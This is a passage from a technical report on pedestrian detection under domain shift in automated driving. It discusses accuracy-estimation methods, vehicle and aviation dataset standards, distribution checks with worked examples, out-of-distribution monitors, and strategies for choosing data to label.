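O'Brien and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector on 10,000 BDD100K images. They picked the three features that were most informative about misses without overlapping too much: image brightness, whether the pedestrian is in the road, and the type of scene. Combining ten levels of brightness, two pedestrian positions (in the road or not) and three types of scene gives 60 groups. They used 70,000 other BDD100K images to form four new domains, split by day or night and by small or large groups of people.

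True recall in these domains ranged from 47% to 87%. The predictions were off by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians outside the road and by 2 to 5 points for those in it, except for large groups in the road at night, for which there was only one image. The in-road predictions were all too low because the 10,000 test images contained only 484 pedestrians in the road, compared with 11,169 elsewhere. The 30 in-road groups averaged 16 pedestrians each, and some had none.

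These are small errors for such a wide range, but the new domains come from the same dataset, so mostly the mix of conditions changed. On two other datasets, Cityscapes and JAAD, the predictions were off by about 10 points, too high on Cityscapes and too low on JAAD. In the BDD100K test, the researchers also found each group's share of the new domain by counting labelled pedestrians, which a developer without labels couldn't do. The developer could find out how often it is dark, but would have to estimate how many people are in the road, including those the detector misses.

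### What the estimates can't rule out

The reversed road sign is also a problem for these methods, because identical inputs can have different correct answers. Garg and colleagues prove that a method can predict the accuracy of every classifier only if the correct answers in the target domain can be determined from the training domain, the target inputs and assumptions about the shift.

A small example shows how the type of shift matters. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of pedestrians and posts. 90% of the pedestrians and 30% of the posts look wide, and the rest look narrow. A network that calls every wide shape a pedestrian and every narrow shape a post is wrong 20% of the time. In the new domain, the share of wide shapes rises from 60% to 78%.

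- Under label shift, there are simply more pedestrians. A share of 80% explains the change, and the error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14%.
- Under covariate shift, a wide shape is still a post 25% of the time, and a narrow one is still a pedestrian 12.5% of the time. The error is 0.78 × 25 + 0.22 × 12.5 = 22%.

The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so a method that is right in one must be wrong in the other.

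The methods also still output accuracy estimates when their assumptions fail. Deng and Zheng note that their model does this even when a new dataset contains entirely different classes, where the estimate is clearly wrong. They suggest first using out-of-distribution detection to reject such cases.

A correct estimate of average accuracy can still hide a dangerous failure. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and a detector misses every wheelchair user, its overall recall falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. None of the methods tested on driving data predicts accuracy nearly that precisely. Measuring recall separately for each group of pedestrians helps only if someone has thought of the right group and labelled enough examples of it. If the test data included only ten wheelchair users, a detector that misses a quarter of such pedestrians on average would still find all ten about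 6% of the time.

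## Using comparisons in validation and data collection

Standards and regulations for automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that their data and tests suit the conditions in which the cars will drive. They mostly let manufacturers decide how to measure the match and how close it must be. Developers can use domain distances to help make those decisions and to choose which recordings to label next.

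### Rules for road vehicles

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a working camera and network miss a pedestrian in fog. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor cars in the field to check that assessment and find new risks.

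ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, expects a dataset to have nine properties, including representativeness, completeness and independence, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Completeness includes covering safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. Independence means that no information leaks between datasets, so training and test drives should not share streets, for example. Developers must also link each safety requirement to data requirements in both directions, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains. A requirement to detect pedestrians at night, for example, needs a matching requirement for night recordings.

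It is less clear how much data is enough. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), both standards require developers to specify edge cases, but a description of the operational design domain (ODD) may not capture every possible scenario. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls finding a meaningful measure of test coverage an open challenge.

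The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis in a predefined area. It relies heavily on three kinds of traffic scenarios. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical situations inside the ODD. Critical scenarios include very rare events and difficult conditions, such as heavy rain or low sun glaring into cameras. Failure scenarios involve broken components. Manufacturers must document how they selected scenarios of each kind. Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

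A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026), the treaty's parties have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

The UN rules require virtual, track and road testing, a documented safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict tests with pass/fail limits. The first versions contain no standard vocabulary for describing an ODD. The drafting group lists this as future work in GlobalAutoRegs' *Activities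 for 2026 and beyond*. Two manufacturers could therefore divide "rain" into different categories, and their coverage figures would not be comparable.

### Representativeness and completeness in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has more specific guidance for machine learning in aircraft, which asks for datasets to be both representative and complete. A dataset is representative if it follows the distribution prescribed for the operating conditions, which developers can check with goodness-of-fit tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. A dataset is complete if it covers the combinations of conditions, which developers check pair by pair. EASA is turning the guidance into rules. It consulted on a first proposal in 2025 and planned a second for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

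Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied the representativeness check to 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters. The chi-squared test that EASA suggests was useless at this scale because it rejected even a variable whose distribution almost exactly matched the intended one.

They replaced it with two measures of how much the data differ from the intended distribution. One is KL divergence from the intended distribution to the data, which they rate "excellent" below 0.05, "good" below 0.15, "moderate" below 0.30, "poor" below 0.50 and "fail" above that. The other is Cramér's V, the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of samples. EASA prescribes no limits for either measure, so the researchers proposed these ratings themselves.

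The relative altitude of the two aircraft shows how the two properties differ. The data filled 90% of the altitude bins but clearly failed on KL divergence, which was 1.04. In most encounters the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other vertically, while the intended distribution was much broader. That distribution was an expert assumption, so the mismatch could also mean that the assumption was wrong. A collision avoidance system arguably needs many tests at nearly equal altitudes.

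The published values of Cramér's V look too small. For small differences, V should be close to the square root of twice the KL divergence. For the distance between the aircraft, the KL divergence is 0.0236, which implies a V of about 0.22, or "moderate", but the paper lists 0.021, or "excellent". An extra division by the square root of the number of bins would produce roughly this error.

### An example with light and weather

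Suppose an ODD covers day and night in dry, rainy and snowy weather. The developer uses traffic and weather records to estimate how often the cars will drive in each of the six combinations, then counts how many of the 10,000 images in a test set show each one. The last column gives a detector's true miss rate for pedestrians in each condition, assuming one pedestrian per image.

| Condition | Expected share | Images | Contribution to KL | Miss rate |
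|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 54% | 6,600 | −0.108 | 2% |
| Day, rain | 12% | 1,300 | −0.010 | 4% |
| Day, snow | 4% | 400 | 0.000 | 10% |
| Night, dry | 22% | 1,600 | 0.070 | 6% |
| Night, rain | 6% | 90 | 0.114 | 15% |
| Night, snow | 2% | 10 | 0.060 | 40% |

Each condition contributes its expected share multiplied by the logarithm of its expected share over its actual share. The contribution is positive for conditions with too few images and negative for those with too many. The total is 0.126. Rainy nights contribute most, followed by dry nights and snowy nights. Stefani and colleagues use the same breakdown to find which parts of a distribution are underrepresented.

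By their scale, 0.126 is "good", even though the dataset has only a twentieth of the expected number of snowy nights. Cramér's V gives a stricter result here, 0.32, which is "poor". Because of the shortage, the average miss rate on the test set would be 3.4%, compared with 5.0% at the expected shares.

Stefani and colleagues check one parameter at a time, which can completely hide a shortage of images for a particular combination of conditions. If the dataset had 4,700 dry, 1,710 rainy and 590 snowy images by day, and 2,900, 90 and 10 by night, the shares of night, rain and snow would all be exactly as expected. The divergences for time of day and weather would both be zero, even though only ten images showed snow at night. A check of combinations would also pass if it required only one image of each. With no misses in ten independent images, the true miss rate on snowy nights could still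 be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

A test set with equal numbers of images from each condition is better for studying rare conditions than one that matches the expected shares. To measure the miss rate on snowy nights to within 5 percentage points, the developer needs about 370 independent images of them. A set that matches the expected shares would need 18,500 images to contain that many, while a set with 370 images of each condition needs only 2,220. The balanced set's KL divergence is 0.50, on the border between "poor" and "fail", and its unweighted average miss rate is 12.8%. Weighting each condition's miss rate by its expected share brings the average back to 5.0%, so the developer can also use the balanced set to estimate the overall miss rate.

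When choosing training data, it also matters that some misses do more harm than others. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure times severity, where exposure is how often a situation occurs. In the example, snowy nights cause 16% of misses. If misses on snowy nights were five times as harmful as others, because cars take longer to stop on snow, they would account for about half of the total harm. As one remedy, Abrecht and colleagues describe an "adjusted exposure", which oversamples severe cases. Counting each snowy night five times would raise its share of the training data from 2% to 9.3%, intentionally making the dataset unrepresentative.

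The expected shares and the severities are hard to know. *CUBICS* (2026) cites research arguing that safety evidence should be organised by scenario, environmental conditions and how often each risk occurs, because driving enough miles to prove safety is infeasible. The whole safety argument then depends on estimates of exposure. If the true share of snowy nights were 6% instead of 2%, with the extra 4 percentage points taken from dry days, the average miss rate would be 6.5% instead of 5.0%.

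### Judging a test set and moving to a new city

Tags such as "rain" are too coarse to show that a test set resembles the target domain. A developer can check more closely by recording unlabelled drives on the intended routes and comparing their embeddings with those of the test set, separately for each condition. The baseline is the distance between two random halves of the new drives.

By contrast, a very small distance between the test set and the *training* set can be a warning that the two share drives or streets, in which case the test score would partly measure memorization.

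For a new city, the developer can start with the change in driving conditions. Suppose the detector from the example moves to a northern city where 15% of driving is on snowy nights and 12% on snowy days. The rest is 35% dry days, 8% rainy days, 25% dry nights and 5% rainy nights. Even if the detector is just as good in each condition, its average miss rate rises from 5.0% to 10.5%. The developer can then compare embeddings to check whether, for example, the new city's dry days look like the old ones. A large distance is a reason to label data there before relying on the old results. The developer still needs a labelled sample if the distance is small, because the studies so far are too small to show at what distance accuracy is maintained.

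In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) tested three pixel-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes on images from other places. The IoU of one network, PSPNet, fell from 86.2% on its training images to 82.5% on Cityscapes images from cities it hadn't seen, 72.8% on KITTI-360 (recorded in Karlsruhe), 59.4% on A2D2 (south-east Germany) and 46.9% on US images from BDD100K.

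Results therefore carried over well to new German cities when the camera and labelling rules stayed the same, but poorly to A2D2, a German dataset with a different camera and rules, so geographic distance explains little of the drop. A2D2 also divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, so correct predictions can be counted as errors. The ranking of the networks changed too. PSPNet was the best of the three on Cityscapes, but a DeepLabv3+ network with a ResNet backbone did better on every other dataset, by more than 10 points on the US images. A developer moving to a new domain should therefore retest the alternatives as well as the chosen network.

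### Setting a limit for use on the road

A monitor in the car can compare incoming data with the training data and raise an alarm when the distance between them exceeds a limit. Setting that limit means trading false alarms against missed problems, and NHTSA's questions about Tesla's degradation detector also involve this trade-off.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, set the limit from an accepted false-alarm rate. They build a score that is high for conditions close to the recorded data and low elsewhere, calculate it for held-out data from the domain, and put the limit at a low percentile of those scores. In the standard version of this calculation, with 999 held-out examples and an accepted rate of 1%, the limit is the tenth-lowest score. A new example from the same domain then falls below the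 limit at most 1% of the time, provided that it and the held-out examples are exchangeable.

This guarantee limits only how often the monitor wrongly rejects familiar data, so the monitor could still accept most of the inputs on which the network fails. A 1% false alarm rate can also be too high. If a camera takes ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A developer could require several alarms in a row before the system responds, but this would slow its reaction.

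A single limit may not suit every situation either. *When and How Severely* (2026) sets a separate limit for each driving scenario, at the level of disturbance where a driving model's path error first exceeds the allowed 15%. Passing another vehicle and stopping at a signal had the same limit, but failures when stopping were more often severe. The paper therefore reports severity alongside each limit and proposes a more cautious response where failures are worse.

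### The Synthia detector

*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) tests a monitor on Synthia, a computer-generated driving dataset. Sämann and Gross froze a trained pixel-labelling network and added a second output branch that rebuilds the input image from the network's features. As in Löhdefink and colleagues' method, a low peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) suggests an unfamiliar domain, but this monitor shares most of its computation with the labelling network and needs no separate autoencoder.

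The researchers trained on 2,392 dawn images and tested on 1,775 dawn images from other sequences and 13,921 images of other seasons, weather and times of day. Single images were hard to classify because the two groups overlapped, with dawn images mostly having a PSNR of 18 to 22 dB and the others 13 to 20 dB. Averaging over 50 consecutive images separated the groups completely.

That average takes ten seconds at Synthia's five images a second, and a car at 30 m/s travels 300 m in that time. Ten seconds is short enough to detect nightfall but too long to react to a sudden fog bank. A higher frame rate might shorten the delay, as Sämann and Gross suggest. But images taken closer together are more alike, so averaging them removes less of the random variation.

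The perfect separation is based on little data. The 1,775 dawn images make only 35 separate groups of 50. Even if the groups were independent, seeing no false alarms in 35 of them would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 8%, or about 30 an hour.

The monitor also can't estimate accuracy. Labelling was much worse outside the training domain, as expected, but among the unfamiliar images mIoU fell slightly as PSNR rose. A developer could use the alarm to slow the car down or switch to another sensor, but shouldn't assume that the network labels an unfamiliar image well because it rebuilds it well.

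### Rejecting unfamiliar pixels

Henriksson and colleagues tried to reject individual pixels instead of whole images. For each pixel, the network outputs 19 class scores. The researchers collected the scores of correctly labelled training pixels, up to a million per class, and calculated their mean μ and covariance matrix S. For a new pixel with scores o, the Mahalanobis distance to its predicted class is

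√((o − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (o − μ)),

which with a single score would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. If correctly labelled road pixels have a road score of 0.90 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.70 is four standard deviations away. The monitor discards the network's answer for pixels beyond a limit.

They require, as an example, that the risk (1 − IoU on the remaining pixels) not exceed 15% and that at least half of the pixels remain. The table shows the share of pixels that remained at 15% risk.

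| Test data | PSPNet | DeepLabv3+, MobileNet | DeepLabv3+, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, US | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

On the US images of BDD100K, the monitor had to discard more than 99% of pixels to reach the required accuracy, which leaves too few for a car to drive on. Keeping half of the pixels would have meant allowing a risk of 28.6%, even with the best network. On A2D2, the same network only just missed the requirement, and allowing a risk of 15.24% would have been enough.

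The method fails because the distance no longer separates correct predictions from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance scored 0.88 or 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images but only 0.54 to 0.73 on BDD100K. With PSPNet, a stricter limit even increased the risk on several datasets, because the monitor discarded correct pixels first.

Results on the road would probably be worse, because a real monitor needs a limit chosen in advance. Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 limits spanning the range of distances in each image, which they describe as infeasible in a moving car. They also point out that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the danger. If the monitor discards the pixels of a pedestrian, the car still has to slow down because something might be there.

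The study does support the more modest conclusion that if a monitor suddenly rejects most pixels, the network has probably left the domain where it works. The developer can then restrict the ODD or collect data in the new domain. The researchers recommend repeating this cycle for each part of the ODD.

### Four ways to choose data for labelling

A fleet records far more data than anyone can label. Selection methods are meant to pick the recordings that will improve the network most for a given labelling budget.

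Suppose each image's embedding is a single number. The labelled images lie at 0 and 1. The unlabelled pool has six night images between 2.0 and 2.5, three snow images at 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and one image at 20 from a camera with mud on its lens. The developer can label only three of the unlabelled images.

| Method | Rule | Images chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Take the images furthest from any labelled image | Mud, two snow |
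| Core-set | Take the furthest image, treat it as labelled, recalculate and repeat | Mud, one snow, one night |
| Distribution matching | Take the group that best resembles a chosen distribution, here the pool | Two night, one snow |
| Model error or uncertainty | Take the images on which the network is wrong or unsure | Depends on the network |

Selecting images by nearest-neighbour distance wastes a label, because it picks two snow images that are almost the same. Core-set selection avoids this by updating the distances after each choice. But both methods pick the image taken through a muddy lens first.

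Distribution matching ignores the mud because it is rare, and it can ignore a rare type of vehicle for the same reason. The developer also has to decide what to match. In the light and weather example, bringing all six conditions to their expected shares would take about 2,000 new labeled images, with about half from dry nights and only about a tenth from snowy nights. That would make the dataset more representative, but it might not be the best way to reduce harm.

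Of the four methods, only selection by uncertainty directly uses the network's outputs, so it can skip unfamiliar images that the network already handles. But it will also skip images on which the network is confidently wrong. Selection by error needs some evidence of the mistake before labelling, such as a disagreement with another sensor or a driver having to brake.

All these methods produce a biased sample, so a developer needs a separate random sample to estimate accuracy in normal driving.

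### Experiments against random selection

A selection method is useful only if it beats choosing the same amount of data at random. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a network that plans a path directly from sensor data. The training set started with 460 ten-second clips, and each method selected more from a pool of 4,141. The table shows driving scores after adding 800 clips.

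| Selection | Driving score | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.41 | |
| Uncertainty | 86.69 | −0.72 |
| Core-set | 88.48 | +1.07 |
| MOSAIC | 88.99 | +1.58 |

MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, divides the pool into groups, here by city. In small pilot runs it measures how the driving score rises as clips from each group are added, and fits the curve

gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ)),

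where n is the number of added clips, a is the most that the group can contribute and τ determines how quickly its benefit runs out. Then it adds clips one at a time from whichever group promises the largest next gain. Suppose Pittsburgh has a = 2 and τ = 100, and Las Vegas has a = 3 and τ = 600. The first Pittsburgh clip adds about 0.02 points and the first Las Vegas clip 0.005. MOSAIC therefore starts with Pittsburgh and turns to Las Vegas after about 139 clips, even though Las Vegas has more to contribute in the long run.

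MOSAIC measures the benefit of data instead of assuming that unfamiliar data is useful. It matched the score from the full training set with 42% fewer clips. However, the comparison controls only for the amount of data, not for the extra computing time that the pilot runs need. Within each city, MOSAIC first takes the clips with the highest "importance", which the paper defines as the current network's driving score on the clip. This would put the easiest clips first, the reverse of selection by error, unless the notation is mistaken.

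The test could also favour methods that spread their choices widely, because it uses NAVSIM's standard split, where most test scenes lie within a few metres of a training scene. Some of the gain could come from covering more of the test streets. Repeating the experiment with training and test scenes on separate streets would show how much.

For perception, random selection can already be very effective. *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (2026) covers detectors that move from clear Cityscapes images to simulated fog. Without any labels from the foggy images, the detector reached 32.6 AP, and with all of them it reached 62.5. These were the results with a random part of the labels:

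| Share of target labels | AP | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.4 | 76% |
| 5% | 58.7 | 87% |
| 10% | 59.9 | 91% |

The paper tested ten more elaborate ways of using these labels, and none gave a stable improvement. It didn't test better ways of choosing which images to label, but its figures imply that even a perfect choice of 10% could hardly gain more than 2.6 points. Fog changes all the images in a similar way, so the network can learn most of what is new from a few random ones. Selection probably matters more when the failures come from rare objects, which a random 1% may not contain.

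*RAFT* (2025) labels only the parts of each image about which the network is least sure. When adapting from Synthia to Cityscapes, it got its best result with 5% of the target labels, and larger budgets did no better. This suggests that additional labels soon stop helping, but without a comparison to random selection at the same budget, the result doesn't show how much the choice of regions helped.

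### When the most distant data is useless

Images can be far from the training data for reasons unrelated to the network's weaknesses. The lens may be dirty, the file may be damaged, or the car may be on a ferry, outside its ODD. A harmless change of camera can also increase the distance. A team that used Löhdefink and colleagues' distances from Cityscapes to choose what to label would have labelled KITTI before BDD100K, even though the network did much worse on BDD100K.

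Some images that differ from the training data are relevant but teach the network little. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied roadside cameras in *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*. Even people often cannot locate distant or half-hidden vehicles in 3D from one such camera. Annotators of existing datasets could locate them only by checking images or lidar scans from a vehicle on the road. Methods that look for uncertain or novel scenes tend to choose images of such vehicles.

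The researchers had people sort images by whether a single view was enough to understand them. They then trained one detector on the clear images and another on the ambiguous ones, with the same labelling budget and class balance. The detector trained on ambiguous images was less accurate for cars and pedestrians and about equal for cyclists. Both used the dataset's original, cross-checked labels, so poor annotation can't explain the difference. In practice, annotators without a second view would also label the ambiguous images less accurately.

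Their own method first favours images for which the detector is confident about depth, while covering near, middle and far ranges. From these it picks images that balance the classes, then images with unusual arrangements of objects. It did significantly better than selecting images by uncertainty. A possible drawback is that the method relies on the current detector to identify clear images. The detector may have low confidence about depth just because a scene is new, and the method would then skip images that could improve it. Ambiguous scenes also occur on the road, so a detector still needs to be tested on them, and the car may need another sensor to handle them.

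As a practical compromise, developers can search by distance first, then remove sensor faults and scenes outside the ODD, group near-duplicates and show people a few examples from each group. They can then label a small batch, retrain the network and compare the result with that of retraining on a random batch of the same size.

The comparison should hold labelling hours constant, not just the number of images, because difficult scenes take longer to label. Going by the labelling times for ACDC and Cityscapes, 100 bad-weather images take as long to label as about 220 clear ones.

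### What companies have published

NVIDIA's work on MOSAIC is one of the more detailed public accounts of data selection by a company, but it is a research experiment on public datasets. Dimlioglu and colleagues write that collections for robots and vehicles can reach hundreds of millions of hours of clips, and that cutting drives into ten-second clips follows industry standards. They publish no company data on either point and don't report whether NVIDIA uses MOSAIC to train networks for cars on the road.

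Valeo's detector was a proof of concept on computer-generated images. Bosch's engineers recommend recording in varied real conditions instead of on a test track, and using monitors in the field to find situations that the ODD description missed. Their paper gives no figures on how often this works.

Tesla's mileage claims concern what its fleet could record, not what the company selects for training.

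Regulators may eventually ask for more. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the Netherlands proposed to a UN working group in October 2026 that manufacturers run an audited AI management system covering the data lifecycle, testing and monitoring. The proposal would regulate the process rather than set specific tests for each product, so manufacturers would still choose how to measure whether their data is good enough.
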